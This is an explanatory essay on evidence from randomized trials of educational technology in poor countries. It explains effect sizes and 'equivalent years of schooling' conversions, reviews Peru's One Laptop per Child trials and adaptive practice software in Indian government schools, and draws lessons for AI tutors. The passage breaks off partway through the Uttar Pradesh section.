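# Educational technology in poor regions: what past rollouts and trials teach about AI tutors

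## The learning problem and how gains are measured

Since about 2005, governments and charities in low- and middle-income countries have given schoolchildren laptops, tablets, practice software and phone lessons. Economists have tested many of these programmes by using a lottery to decide which pupils or schools were offered them. Since 2023, researchers have tested AI tutors in the same way. An AI tutor is software that teaches or coaches a pupil in conversation. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to write replies to whatever the user types or says. Some of the results sound startling, such as two years of schooling gained in six weeks. Readers can judge such a figure only if they know how researchers calculate it and how little many children learn in an ordinary school year.

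The usual measure of the problem is learning poverty, the share of children who cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. UNICEF's *70 per cent of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'* (2022) reports that the World Bank, UNICEF and their partners estimated it at 70 percent across low- and middle-income countries. That estimate came largely from simulations of the effects of pandemic school closures. For 2019, the World Bank's *Turning the tide on global learning poverty* gives 57 percent, and 86 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. In the simulations, sub-Saharan Africa's rate rose only to 89 percent, because most schools there closed for just a few months, while Latin America's rose from about 50 percent to 80. The measure also counts children who are out of school as unable to read. On that basis the World Bank puts Kenya, one of the better performers in its region, at 79 percent. The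 data are old and partly modelled, but even the lower global figure means that more than half of these children reach the end of primary age unable to read a simple text.

Most of them are in school. UNICEF's *Foundational learning* attributes the problem to a mismatch between the lesson and what the pupil can already do. This mismatch is hard to avoid when children in one class are several years apart in attainment. Adam and Lester's *How is AI Disrupting Teachers’ Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (2026) lists large classes and a shortage of qualified teachers as the other obstacles to individual help. Nigeria's public primary schools have 592,077 teachers for 31.8 million pupils, or about 54 pupils per teacher, according to ministry data in The Sun Nigeria's *Alarming teacher shortage in public schools* (2026). A teacher who split a five-hour day evenly among 54 pupils would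 have between five and six minutes for each. Recruitment will not close the gap soon. UNESCO and its partners project that the world needs 50 million more teachers by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026).

Tutoring is an old way to teach pupils of mixed levels, and much of its scientific reputation comes from one paper. In 1984 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor scored, on average, two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores around the average, so the average tutored pupil outscored about 98 percent of the ordinary class. Bloom called this the "2 sigma problem", after the symbol for a standard deviation, because no school system could afford a tutor for every child. Advocates of AI tutoring still start from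 Bloom's result, as the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria* does.

Bloom's figure has not held up. It came from short experiments by two doctoral students, in which the tutored pupils, unlike the ordinary class, also took regular tests and had their mistakes corrected. Later attempts to reproduce the result average about half an SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 70th percentile. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomized trials from rich countries and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, which is still large by the standards of education research. A gain of 0.3 SD from a chatbot would therefore be respectable compared with these later estimates, though far short of Bloom's figure.

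### Four things called educational technology

The simplest kind of educational technology is a device alone, a laptop or tablet given to a child with perhaps some books and games on it but no plan for what to do next. Adaptive software is a practice program that picks each exercise from a fixed bank according to the pupil's earlier answers, so that a twelve-year-old who cannot subtract gets subtraction. Remote human teaching uses technology only to connect the pupil with a person, as when a teacher rings a family once a week and works through sums with the child. AI tutors are the newest kind. We can infer little about one kind from results for another, so general evidence on edtech is a weak argument for or against a chatbot.

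Adaptive software has the best record so far. In *Education Technology*, a review of the evidence from developing countries, Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025) find the most consistent gains in programs that identify a pupil's starting point, set practice at that level, give immediate feedback and require mastery before moving on. They suggest treating AI tutors, for now, as an extension of such programs. Product labels are a poor guide to whether something is an AI tutor or adaptive software. Adam and Lester cite a 2022 UNICEF review in which 28 of 40 personalised-learning products already used some form of AI, mostly older kinds, and many adaptive programs have since added a chatbot.

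Older tutoring systems choose from scripted replies and stored questions, and they struggle when a pupil asks something the script doesn't cover, as Burns (2026) explains in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*. A language model instead composes its explanation and next question from what the pupil has just written. This saves the expense of writing exercises for every level of difficulty, but it means teachers can't check and correct the material before children see it, as they can with a fixed bank of exercises. Khan Academy, the American charity behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, makes users acknowledge in its terms that the product "may include errors (including without limitation maths errors)". Singh and colleagues add that the tutor may help so much that the pupil stops thinking, and that chatting may crowd out practice, so that learning falls while the usage statistics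 look healthy.

### What a trial measures

In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered a programme. For example, a head teacher with a class of 60 draws 30 names at random and offers those pupils sessions with an AI tutor after school. The other 30 go home as usual. Two months later all 60 sit the same test, marked out of 100. Because the draw was random, the two groups should be alike in ability, family income and everything else, apart from chance differences, so the head teacher can credit a later difference in scores to the programme.

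Suppose the pupils not drawn in the lottery average 40, with a standard deviation (SD) of 20, so that about two-thirds of them score between 20 and 60. The 30 pupils who were drawn average 45. The 5-point gap divided by 20 is 0.25 SD. This is the effect of assignment, which economists call intent to treat. It compares everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, including pupils who had the offer but never turned up.

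Now suppose that only 20 of the 30 ever came. If the offer did nothing for the ten who stayed away, the whole difference came from the other 20, so their average gain was five points divided by two-thirds, which is 7.5 points, or 0.375 SD. This is the effect of use, or treatment on the treated. The head teacher could not get it by comparing the 20 attenders with the 30 who went home, because children who attend week after week are probably keener, or live nearer, and might have scored better anyway. In practice, pupils also attend for different amounts of time. If researchers count as users only the pupils who passed some number of hours, the calculation treats those who fell just short as if they had gained nothing, which raises the estimated effect of use.

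A ministry deciding whether to buy the programme should look first at the effect of assignment, because it will also pay for places that children don't use. The effect of use measures how much the software helps the children who use it. People may be tempted to quote this number instead because it is larger.

Sixty pupils are far too few to measure gains reliably. With 30 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more, in either direction, about one time in three, even if the tutor had no effect. Published trials therefore enrol hundreds or thousands of pupils, and even then the uncertainty can be large. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, reports an effect of assignment of 0.258 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

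The size of a standard deviation also varies between groups of pupils. If scores in the invented class were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would count as 0.5 SD. Angrist, Evans, Filmer and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently*, which compares over 200 education programmes and policies in 52 countries. They point out that comparing studies by standard deviations assumes that the distance between an average pupil and one at the 66th percentile is the same in fourth-grade mathematics in Kenya as in twelfth-grade history in Peru.

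### From standard deviations to years of schooling

Few finance ministers, and fewer parents, know what to make of 0.25 SD. Two economists at the World Bank, Evans and Yuan, in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, therefore proposed dividing a programme's effect by what pupils normally learn in a year:

equivalent years of schooling = effect in SD ÷ SD gained in a normal school year

A World Bank blog post gives the example of a child who would ordinarily improve by 0.5 SD in a year. If a programme adds 0.25 SD to that, the child has gained half an equivalent year.

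The divisor, the amount pupils learn in a year of school, is hard to measure because almost no country tests its pupils every year on one continuous scale. Evans and Yuan therefore estimated it from adults. An earlier draft, *The Economic Returns to Interventions that Increase Learning* (Evans and Yuan, 2017), sets out the method. They took reading scores from surveys of urban adults in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam, and compared people with one year of schooling to people with two, and so on up to twelve. The average difference per year of schooling was 0.15 SD, and it was as high as 0.21 SD in a statistical model that allows for age and sex.

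Dividing the 0.258 SD from Sierra Leone by 0.21 gives 1.2 years, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 1.7, which is the range Google reported. The "1.5 to 2 years" quoted for an after-school chatbot programme in Nigeria instead comes from two test results, both divided by a single rate of a little over 0.15 SD a year. Pupils gained 0.238 SD in English, which converts to 1.5 years, and 0.31 SD on the test as a whole, which converts to 2.

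Google also described the Sierra Leone result as a move from the 50th percentile to the 60th, which sounds much smaller than more than a year of school but is the same result. The figure in years is large because it is the gain divided by what pupils normally learn in a year, and ordinary schooling in these countries adds very little to reading. A given gain therefore equals more years of schooling where schools are worse. At the rate Evans and Yuan found for Bolivia, 0.08 SD a year, the Sierra Leone result would equal more than three years. At the 0.5 SD a year in the blog example, it would equal about six months. In neither case would pupils have covered the syllabus for that period.

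Analysts disagree on which divisor to use when converting effects from standard deviations (SD) into months or years of progress. In the brief by Adam and Lester, an effect of 0.53 SD in Kenya equals about seven months of progress, on a British scale that they advise reading with caution. Two smaller effects equal more time, with 0.43 SD in India converted to 1.9 years and 0.36 SD in Ghana to one year.

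Adults' scores may also be a poor guide to a thirteen-year-old's progress in mathematics. The surveys tested general reading, while the trials mostly use tests written to fit the lessons, on which scores are easier to raise. The test behind the Nigerian figure of 0.31 included questions on digital skills and AI. Adults forget some of what they learned, which would make a year of school look less productive than it was and inflate gains converted into years of schooling. Able children stay in school longer, which has the opposite effect. The adults' scores also reflect learning that lasted, whereas most researchers test pupils as soon as the programme stops. Of 70 evaluations in a 2015 review that Evans and Yuan cite, only a tenth collected any data more than a month after the programme ended.

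Evans and Yuan concede most of this, but reply that health economists usefully count years of healthy life lost to disease on equally rough assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the conversion as a way to communicate results. But dividing every result by the same number leaves the ranking of programmes unchanged, so the conversion makes results more vivid without adding information. American testing specialists have the same dispute. In *The time trap*, Betebenner and DePascale (2024) call it misguided to report state test results as "years of learning".

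Learning-adjusted years of schooling use a steadier benchmark, the amount pupils learn in a year in a high-performing school system. If children attend school for ten years and learn half as much each year as children in the best systems, they have had five learning-adjusted years. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare programmes that keep children in school with programmes that teach them more while they are there. To convert a gain in test scores into learning-adjusted years, they usually divide it by about 0.8 SD, several times the divisor that Evans and Yuan use.

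Analysts then divide the gain by cost and report learning-adjusted years per $100. If the tutor in the invented class costs $50 a pupil, its 0.25 SD comes to 0.3 of a learning-adjusted year, or 0.6 per $100. In equivalent years of schooling, the same tutor at the same price delivers between 2.4 and 3.3 per $100, so readers have to check which kind of year a figure uses. Analysts can triple either figure by assuming that the gain lasts through three remaining years of school and counting it once for each year. Angrist and colleagues find that many programmes are not cost-effective, while some of the best deliver more than three learning-adjusted years per $100.

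Very cheap programmes do oddly well on any measure of learning gained per dollar. One in Madagascar told families how much more educated people earn, at a cost of 40 cents a pupil, and test scores rose by 0.2 SD. Evans and Yuan convert that to 430 equivalent years of schooling per $100, "if ever possible". No one could spend $100 per child telling families about wages, and telling them again would presumably add little.

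## Laptops for schoolchildren in Peru

Peru bought more machines from One Laptop per Child (OLPC) than any other country, and economists have since studied their effects on pupils in two large randomized trials. OLPC is a non-profit that grew out of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's founder, Nicholas Negroponte, announced a $100 laptop in 2005, though governments ended up paying about $200 apiece. In *one laptop per child* (2005), his article for The Economist, he set the goal of a laptop for each of the world's more than one billion schoolchildren.

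The idea behind the laptop came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the same lab. Papert held that children learn mathematics best by using it to make something, such as a program or a picture, and Stanford University's *Constructionism* (2007) traces the laptop's design to this theory. Negroponte had also tried something similar in 2002, when he gave 20 children in a Cambodian village laptops with internet connections. He reported that they and their families easily taught themselves to navigate the internet, according to Stanford University's *History of OLPC* (2007). His report is evidence that children can learn to use a computer without a teacher, but it doesn't show that they will learn to read or do arithmetic on one.

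OLPC asked governments to follow five principles: children own their laptops, the children are aged 6 to 12, every child and teacher gets a laptop, the laptops connect to each other or to the internet, and the software is free and open. OLPC's website had little information on how to use the laptops in lessons or what teachers should do, according to *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012), the report of the first Peruvian trial. Negroponte did not think teachers were essential. In 2011 he proposed dropping tablets from helicopters into remote areas, and he later said he wanted to reach children without "educators" having to go to the village, according to Education Week's *Peru's Laptop Program Gets Mixed Grades* (2012).

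### What reached the schools

In 2008, Peru gave out 40,000 laptops to about 500 small schools in poor regions, starting with those that had electricity and internet access. Most of the remaining schools in the poorest areas had no internet, so the government dropped the internet requirement for the second stage, in 2009. It eventually handed out about 900,000 laptops.

Each laptop carried 39 programs, including a word processor, a calculator, puzzles, music software, three programming environments and parts of Wikipedia. It also held about 200 e-books, in communities where only a quarter of families owned more than five books. None of the programs directly taught the mathematics or language curriculum. Teachers were supposed to take a 40-hour course, and about 70 percent attended. Teachers had no clear guidance on which activities suited which lesson.

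Many children could not take the laptops home either. The government would not replace a badly damaged or stolen machine, so some head teachers locked the laptops up, and some parents refused to have them at home for fear of having to pay. Theft was rare, at 0.3 percent of the laptops, but only about 40 percent of pupils had taken theirs home in the week before the researchers visited.

Oscar Becerra, the official who ran the programme until 2011, defended handing out laptops without first improving the teaching. He told Education Week that a 2007 census had found that more than 90 percent of Peruvian teachers lacked basic mathematics, and said, "We knew from the start that it wouldn't be possible to improve the teachers". His successor, Sandro Marcone, described the same decision as delivering computers "without preparing the teachers".

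### The first trial

Cristia and colleagues compared 209 rural primary schools chosen by lottery to receive laptops with 110 that were not chosen. They tested pupils in late 2010, after about 15 months. By then, the schools chosen for laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others, and 82 percent of their pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26 percent in the others.

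The laptops did not raise scores in mathematics or language. The average difference between the groups was 0.003 SD, and the trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.11 SD. Enrolment did not change, though nearly all children of primary age were already enrolled. Attendance, motivation and time spent reading or doing homework did not improve either.

The laptops' records help explain the test scores. Pupils used the laptops mostly during school hours, in sessions of about 40 minutes, but they mainly opened the word processor, the browser, games, music programs and the sound and video recorder. Programming, the activity closest to Papert's theory, made up 5 percent of the applications opened.

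The one encouraging result came from three tests of general mental skills: completing visual patterns, listing words that begin with a given letter, and matching symbols to numbers at speed. Pupils with laptops did better by 0.09 to 0.13 SD, which Cristia and colleagues converted into about five months of normal progress. Becerra called this "spectacular". But children in these schools normally add only about two words a year on the word-listing test, so the gain there was about one extra word in three minutes. The evidence was also weak, as only the pattern test came close to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and staff in 40 percent of schools gave pupils too long on the other two tests, though equally often in both groups. When Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) published the study in a journal under the same title, they described the evidence on general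 skills as inconclusive.

### Ten years of records

Fifteen months may be too short to judge a new tool. Teachers might need years to learn to use it, and a child who grows up with a computer might stay in school longer even if test scores don't improve at first. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) looked for both kinds of delayed benefit in 531 other rural primary schools, after a lottery had assigned 296 of them to the programme. The study used different schools because the government gave laptops to the first trial's comparison group after that trial ended.

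They relied mainly on government records: the yearly school census, national examinations, and a register that has tracked every Peruvian pupil since 2012, including university applications and admissions. An earlier draft by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), *Laptops in the Long-Run*, gives the figures in the most detail.

One analysis followed the schools from 2009 to 2016, using the national examination taken each year by a new group of second-graders. The schools with laptops did not pull ahead over the years, although they should have if teachers were learning to use the laptops. Over the whole period, their scores were about 0.05 SD lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could rule out average gains of more than 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading.

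The other analysis followed the pupils, some of them from second grade to the end of secondary school. By eighth grade, those from laptop schools scored 0.03 SD higher in mathematics and 0.01 SD lower in reading than those from comparison schools, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. They were also no more likely to finish primary or secondary school, or to enter university.

The comparison schools got some laptops from 2011 and had about 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This could have hidden a benefit if a few shared laptops help as much as one per pupil. But the results for 2009 and 2010, when the comparison schools had almost no laptops, also show no benefit.

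### Did the laptops hold pupils back?

The abstract that the Inter-American Development Bank posted for the 2024 draft of *Laptops in the Long-Run* reported "negative and significant effects" on finishing primary and secondary school on time. The 2025 abstract reports no significant effects on completion. The researchers do not explain the change of wording, but the draft's figures may explain it.

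| Outcome | Comparison schools | Difference in laptop schools (percentage points) | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished primary on time | 69.6% | −2.2 | 0.134 |
| Finished primary at all | 95.7% | −0.2 | 0.314 |
| Finished secondary on time | 66.4% | −3.1 | 0.134 |
| Applied to university on time | 16.8% | −2.3 | 0.134 |
| Entered university on time | 6.0% | −1.1 | 0.158 |

Fewer pupils finished on time, but almost as many finished primary school eventually, so even the draft had no evidence that laptops made children drop out.

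The q-value in the last column corrects for the number of outcomes tested. Cueto and colleagues tested 13 outcomes for pupils. If the laptops had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be about an even chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level. A q-value of 0.134 means that about 13 percent of results with q-values up to that level should be expected to be false alarms. Researchers usually want no more than 5 or 10 percent. The draft already advised caution about the on-time results for this reason.

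The estimates barely changed. In a summary of their published paper, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) put the fall in on-time primary school completion at 2.1 points instead of 2.2, and say the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The change therefore seems to come mostly from how strictly the researchers interpreted nearly the same numbers.

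The researchers still report slower progress from grade to grade. In an average year, 86.9 percent of pupils in comparison schools moved up, compared with about one percentage point fewer in laptop schools. In a school of 50 children, that is one more child held back every two years. This result is also fragile. The researchers acknowledge in VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) that it is only just statistically significant at the 10 percent level after correcting for multiple tests. In the draft, they estimated the effect in five ways, and only two of the estimates were significant at the 5 percent level even without that correction. Peruvian teachers decide who repeats a year, so a small effect could reflect their opinion of pupils' effort as well as what the pupils knew.

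### Why scores did not rise

The most common explanation is that the laptops had too little to do with lessons. Inter-American Dialogue (2014), a policy institute in Washington, calls a programme "guided" if it specifies the subject, the software and the weekly hours of use, and cites Peru's as one that did not. For example, in a lesson at a Lima school described by Education Week, a teacher asked second-graders to type the numbers from 200 to 300. The children knew their numbers, but many struggled because they didn't know how to start a new line.

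Teachers also made little use of the laptops. In 2013 the researchers surveyed 140 of the 531 schools. The programme had raised the share of teachers trained on the laptops from 28 to about 63 percent, yet these teachers did no better on a test of how to use them. They reported 4.5 hours of computer use in class a week, against 3.7 in the comparison schools. By then the trial was comparing schools with very different numbers of laptops but fairly similar amounts of computer use. The trial is therefore strong evidence against buying every child a laptop the way Peru did, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if teachers used computers heavily and well.

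More of the same training would probably not have solved the problem. In the first trial, pupils whose teachers had taken the course improved no more than pupils in schools without laptops. Neither trial can separate the effects of bad training from those of unsuitable software, because all the laptop schools received roughly the same package. Programmes that paired devices with teaching software, such as those in India and Malawi, had better results, which suggests that the software mattered a good deal.

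The laptops may have taken time away from something more useful, but the evidence is mixed. Cristia and colleagues found no change in time spent on homework or reading. Yamada, Lavado and Montenegro (2016), in *The Effect of One Laptop per Child on Teachers’ Pedagogical Practices*, analysed the same trial and found that laptops made pupils four percentage points less likely to do homework and eight points more likely to watch television. They also found less group work in class. But their method implies that doing homework raises language scores by four standard deviations, which is not believable, since it is twice the effect Bloom claimed for a personal tutor. *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) describes a separate trial that gave about 1,000 laptops to children in Lima to use at home. Teachers there reported that the children with laptops put less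 effort into school. Displaced effort could explain a small loss, but Peru's results can be explained without it.

OLPC's supporters also argued that Peru had not followed the program's principles. Beuermann and colleagues tested home use directly, and the Lima children's test scores did not rise. The evidence on internet access is mixed. Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, in *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access*, found no significant effect on mathematics or reading when they gave Peruvian children internet access. However, Cueto and colleagues cite a non-randomized study of Peruvian schools that gained a connection, in which scores were 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five years. Uruguay gave every primary pupil a connected laptop to take home, and a later study there found no effect on finishing secondary school. Following the principles fully might have helped Peru a little, but there is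 not much reason to expect a large gain.

### Digital skills as a goal

Marcone objected that the first trial had judged the laptops with a pencil-and-paper test. "What if they had tested 21st-century skills?" he asked. OLPC's own defence was that the main aim had been social inclusion (Oppenheimer, 2012, *One laptop per child plan works*).

Marcone's objection is fair, since families in a village without computers may reasonably want their children to learn to use one, whatever happens to their arithmetic. The 2013 survey included the kind of test he had in mind. Pupils in laptop schools scored 0.4 SD higher at operating OLPC's own laptop. On an ordinary computer their advantage was 0.17 SD and only marginally significant, and there was no significant difference in using the internet. The OLPC laptop's operating environment was quite unlike Windows, so much of what the children had learned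 was how to use that particular machine.

The survey did not settle whether the programme improved general mental skills. Pupils in laptop schools scored 0.14 SD higher on the combined measure, a slightly larger difference than in the first trial, but with only 140 schools it could be due to chance. The 2026 summary says that the programme did not improve these skills, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

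Even if digital skills were the goal, a laptop for every child was an expensive way to teach them. Each laptop cost about $200, while Peru spent about $438 a year on each primary pupil. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?*, suggest that schools could run adaptive software in a shared computer room instead. Marcone said in 2012 that the ministry would never again hand out computers "like candy", but Peru distributed about a million tablets during the pandemic.

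## Adaptive practice software in Indian government schools

The best-studied educational technology in India began with a program that taught the syllabus, which the laptops in Peru lacked. The machines, timetable and staff came later. Mindspark, adaptive practice software from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, produced large gains in a small after-school trial in Delhi in 2015. Researchers and state governments have since tried to get similar gains during lessons in ordinary government schools, at a price a state could pay. Economists have tested three of these attempts, in Rajasthan, Andhra Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh.

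These programs all address the spread of attainment within a class. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) measured this spread in 40 government schools in Rajasthan, using Mindspark's own placement test. The average eighth-grader was at a fourth-grade level in mathematics, and pupils in that grade ranged from second-grade level to eighth. Almost 80 percent of the variation was within classrooms, so a teacher who followed the eighth-grade textbook was teaching material that most of the class could not yet do. A national policy meant to reduce dropout also required schools to move children up each year regardless of what they had learned.

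### How the software chooses an exercise

A pupil first takes a diagnostic test in which each question depends on the answers so far. The test continues until the program has placed the pupil at a grade level, and practice starts there. *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)* (PAL Works, 2026), a brochure from a group that promotes such software in India, gives the example of a child learning to add two-digit numbers with carrying. The program first checks whether the child understands tens and ones and can add without carrying. If the trouble is carrying, the program goes back to easier questions on grouping ten ones into a ten, with explanations, and then returns to the original sums step by step.

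How far back the program should go is not obvious, since a pupil who keeps reviewing old material may never reach the new. In Andhra Pradesh, researchers are comparing two versions of the same software. When a pupil gets stuck, one version goes back as far as three or four grade levels and the other no more than one. Pupils are assigned a version at random, and neither they nor their teachers know which. According to the researchers' entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register their trials, early results show pupils using the version that goes further back doing better by about one percentage point on the software's own tests.

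The software takes older pupils back to material far below their grade. In the second year of the Rajasthan trial, Mindspark gave eighth-graders about 3.7 million mathematics questions, more than 97 percent of which were below eighth-grade level.

### The after-school centres in Delhi

*Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports on 619 pupils, mostly in grades 6 to 9, who had expressed interest in Mindspark centres in low-income parts of Delhi. A lottery gave 314 of them free places. The centres offered 90-minute sessions after school, six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session on the software and the other half in a small group with a teaching assistant, who helped with homework and schoolwork.

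After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the losers. These figures measure the effect of winning the lottery, and the winners attended only a little over half of the sessions. The researchers estimate that a pupil who attended for 90 days would have gained 0.6 SD in mathematics. Weak pupils gained about as much as strong ones. This was a larger improvement on their usual progress, since the weakest third of the losers made almost none over the same months.

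The lottery winners got the software, up to nine extra hours of study a week, and a small group with an adult who knew them. The losers got nothing after school. The lottery therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, and the researchers described their result as the combined effect of technology and an instructor. Another trial in Delhi, of after-school group tuition without the software, had found no gain, so extra hours with an adult are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Matching exercises to the pupil's level may not be the whole explanation either. A later experiment in Rajasthan that varied only this found no average gain in mathematics, although the weakest pupils benefited.

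Practical obstacles also meant that a state could not simply copy the centres. The pupils were volunteers, the centres paid rent and employed their own staff, and the programme cost about $180 per pupil a year.

### Into the school day in Rajasthan

Government schools already had pupils, rooms and teachers, but running the software there meant giving up lesson time. Replacing lessons with software had worked poorly before. In an earlier Indian trial, computer practice helped pupils when it was added to lessons but did serious harm when it replaced them. In Brazil, schools that gave one mathematics period a week to Khan Academy's free videos and exercises saw no improvement.

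Muralidharan and Singh worked with the state government and Educational Initiatives to fit Mindspark into the school timetable. From 80 schools with the infrastructure for a computer lab, they paired those with similar enrolment and randomly chose one of each pair to get the programme. The 40 programme schools, with about 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8, received laptops with extra batteries for power cuts. Each school also got a locally hired assistant, on about $150 a month, who looked after the machines and helped pupils log in but did not teach. The regular teacher was supposed to come to the lab and keep order. There was not enough space or money for one laptop per pupil, so when a class was too large, two pupils of similar level shared a keyboard and mouse, each with their own headphones.

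Every grade had six lab periods a week, three for mathematics and three for Hindi. These replaced about a quarter of ordinary mathematics and Hindi lessons in primary grades, and 40 to 50 percent in grades 6 to 8.

After 18 months, pupils in the programme schools scored 0.22 SD higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than pupils in the comparison schools, on tests the researchers built from questions outside Mindspark. The comparison pupils gained 0.47 SD in mathematics and 0.31 SD in Hindi over the same period, so the programme increased normal progress by about half in mathematics and about two-thirds in Hindi.

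Extra study time explains little of these gains, whereas in Delhi the researchers could not rule it out as an explanation. Some programme schools took periods from other subjects to make up for the lost lessons, so total time for mathematics and Hindi in grades 6 to 8 was about 25 percent higher. But when Muralidharan and Singh looked only at grades where total time had not risen, the gains were almost the same, at 0.21 SD and 0.18 SD.

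The gains did not carry over to official exams in the programme's first two years. In grades 5 and 8, pupils in programme schools did no better on these exams than the others, and most of the estimated differences were slightly negative. The exams cover the syllabus for each grade, so a thirteen-year-old who has moved from third-grade to fifth-grade arithmetic has learned a good deal but will still fail most eighth-grade questions. The teachers seem to have understood this. Nearly all of those interviewed called Mindspark useful, but only about a third said it helped pupils do well in exams. It is somewhat reassuring that scores did not clearly fall, given how much grade-level teaching the pupils had missed.

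#### What happened when the assistants left

Pupils in the usage analysis averaged about 32 hours on Mindspark mathematics in the second year, equivalent to 16 to 18 weeks at the timetabled maximum of two hours a week. Each additional ten hours was associated with a gain of 0.07 SD. Some of this gain may reflect keener pupils using the software more, though the researchers controlled for earlier scores and compared pupils within the same class.

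The assistants were the largest recurring cost, so in the third year the programme gave each one three or four schools to cover. Use of the software fell to about half its previous level. Managers saw this in the usage data and pressed the schools, and use recovered by November, but the total for the year was still about 15 percent lower. The estimated gain in mathematics for that year alone was 0.10 SD, compared with 0.14 SD the year before, although the difference could be due to chance. The gain per hour did not fall. Observers had found teachers present for only about half of the lab time they sampled, so the assistants had probably kept many sessions going.

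By the end of the third year, the total effect was 0.24 SD in mathematics, hardly more than after 18 months. Pupils forget, and Muralidharan and Singh estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of a gain in test scores lasts from one year to the next. This is a reason to distrust cost-effectiveness figures that count the same gain again for each remaining year of school. The researchers had planned to follow the pupils for longer but gave up when the pandemic closed the schools for about 18 months.

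#### What it cost

With the price of the laptops spread over five years, the programme cost about $41 per pupil in the first year, $37 in the second and $25 in the third, when there were fewer assistants. Over the first four to five months, it produced a little under half of the gain in Delhi, for less than a quarter of the annual cost there. Mindspark added little to the roughly $565 a year that the state was spending on each pupil.

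Mindspark's low price helped it spread. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that over 2,200 government schools in thirteen states, with more than 266,000 pupils, were using it in 2024–25. Muralidharan and Singh mention recent versions with one assistant for every eight schools. It is not yet known whether pupils still use the software enough under that arrangement, and the third year in Rajasthan gives some reason to worry.

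### A state's own programme in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh ran its programme itself, whereas in Rajasthan outside funders had paid for the labs and the software company had set them up. In 2019 Andhra Pradesh gave each of 520 schools 30 tablets with mathematics software from the company ConveGenius, for pupils in grades 6 to 9. It told teachers to hold two of their eight weekly mathematics periods in the tablet lab. Field staff, each responsible for 10 to 15 schools, fixed technical problems and checked usage.

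The software also stays closer to the syllabus than Mindspark did. At the start of each chapter, it tests whether the pupil has the earlier skills the chapter requires and provides remedial videos and questions on any that are missing. A pupil may still go back several grades, but only to prepare for the lesson the class is studying.

A University of Chicago group led by the Nobel-winning economist Michael Kremer evaluated the programme from 2023 to 2025. The trial covered about 14,000 pupils and compared 60 schools that had the software with 60 that carried on as usual. Larger numbers in press reports refer to the state's whole programme, which PAL Works put at 1,224 schools and 325,000 pupils by January 2026.

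After 17 months, pupils in the programme schools were 0.43 SD ahead of comparison pupils in mathematics. According to PAL Works's summary, they had gained 0.74 SD, while the comparison pupils had gained 0.31 SD. EducationWorld, an Indian magazine, reports the result as 2.31 equivalent years of schooling for girls and 1.54 for boys, and says girls used the software more. Using Evans and Yuan's figure of 0.21 SD per year of schooling, the average difference of 0.43 SD equals about two years.

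This is twice the effect in Rajasthan, over about the same period and with less time timetabled for mathematics. However, pupils took the final test on tablets, and those in the programme schools had been practising mathematics on tablets for 17 months, while the comparison schools had not been given tablets. Part of the difference in scores could therefore be familiarity with the device. To check this, a follow-up covering 80 of the 120 schools compares scores on paper and on tablets.

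The registry entry also leaves the selection of schools unclear. It describes a random assignment of 120 schools, but also describes the researchers drawing the programme schools from the 500 or so already in the state's scheme, with odds that depended on how much each had used the software. If heavier users were more likely to be picked, the result would overstate the benefit for the average school. According to Cupito (2025), *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*, the researchers registered the trial only in January 2025, about a year and a half after it began. Late registration matters less than it might, because the trial had one obvious main outcome.

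Even so, a gain of this size is unusual in a programme run and funded by a state government, and pupils did not need many hours to achieve it. They used the software for an average of 35.3 hours each, according to a digest of press coverage by Unacademy, an Indian exam-preparation company. Over 17 months, that is about half an hour a week, including holidays.

Field staff visited these schools only occasionally, whereas Rajasthan had begun with an assistant in every lab. The researchers have randomly assigned 524 schools to receive either more frequent or less frequent visits and are tracking use of the software to find out how much the visits matter. They have not yet published the result.

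### The same software, with and without someone to run it

The trial in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, directly tested the human part of the programme. In November 2022 the state's Social Welfare Department began offering Khan Academy in 105 of its boarding schools, which take pupils from grade 6 upwards. The schools had tablets, and mathematics teachers got two training sessions, a helpline, WhatsApp groups and a scheme of awards for schools that used the platform most. In the 2023–24 school year, only 44 percent of the 27,309 registered pupils opened Khan Academy at all.

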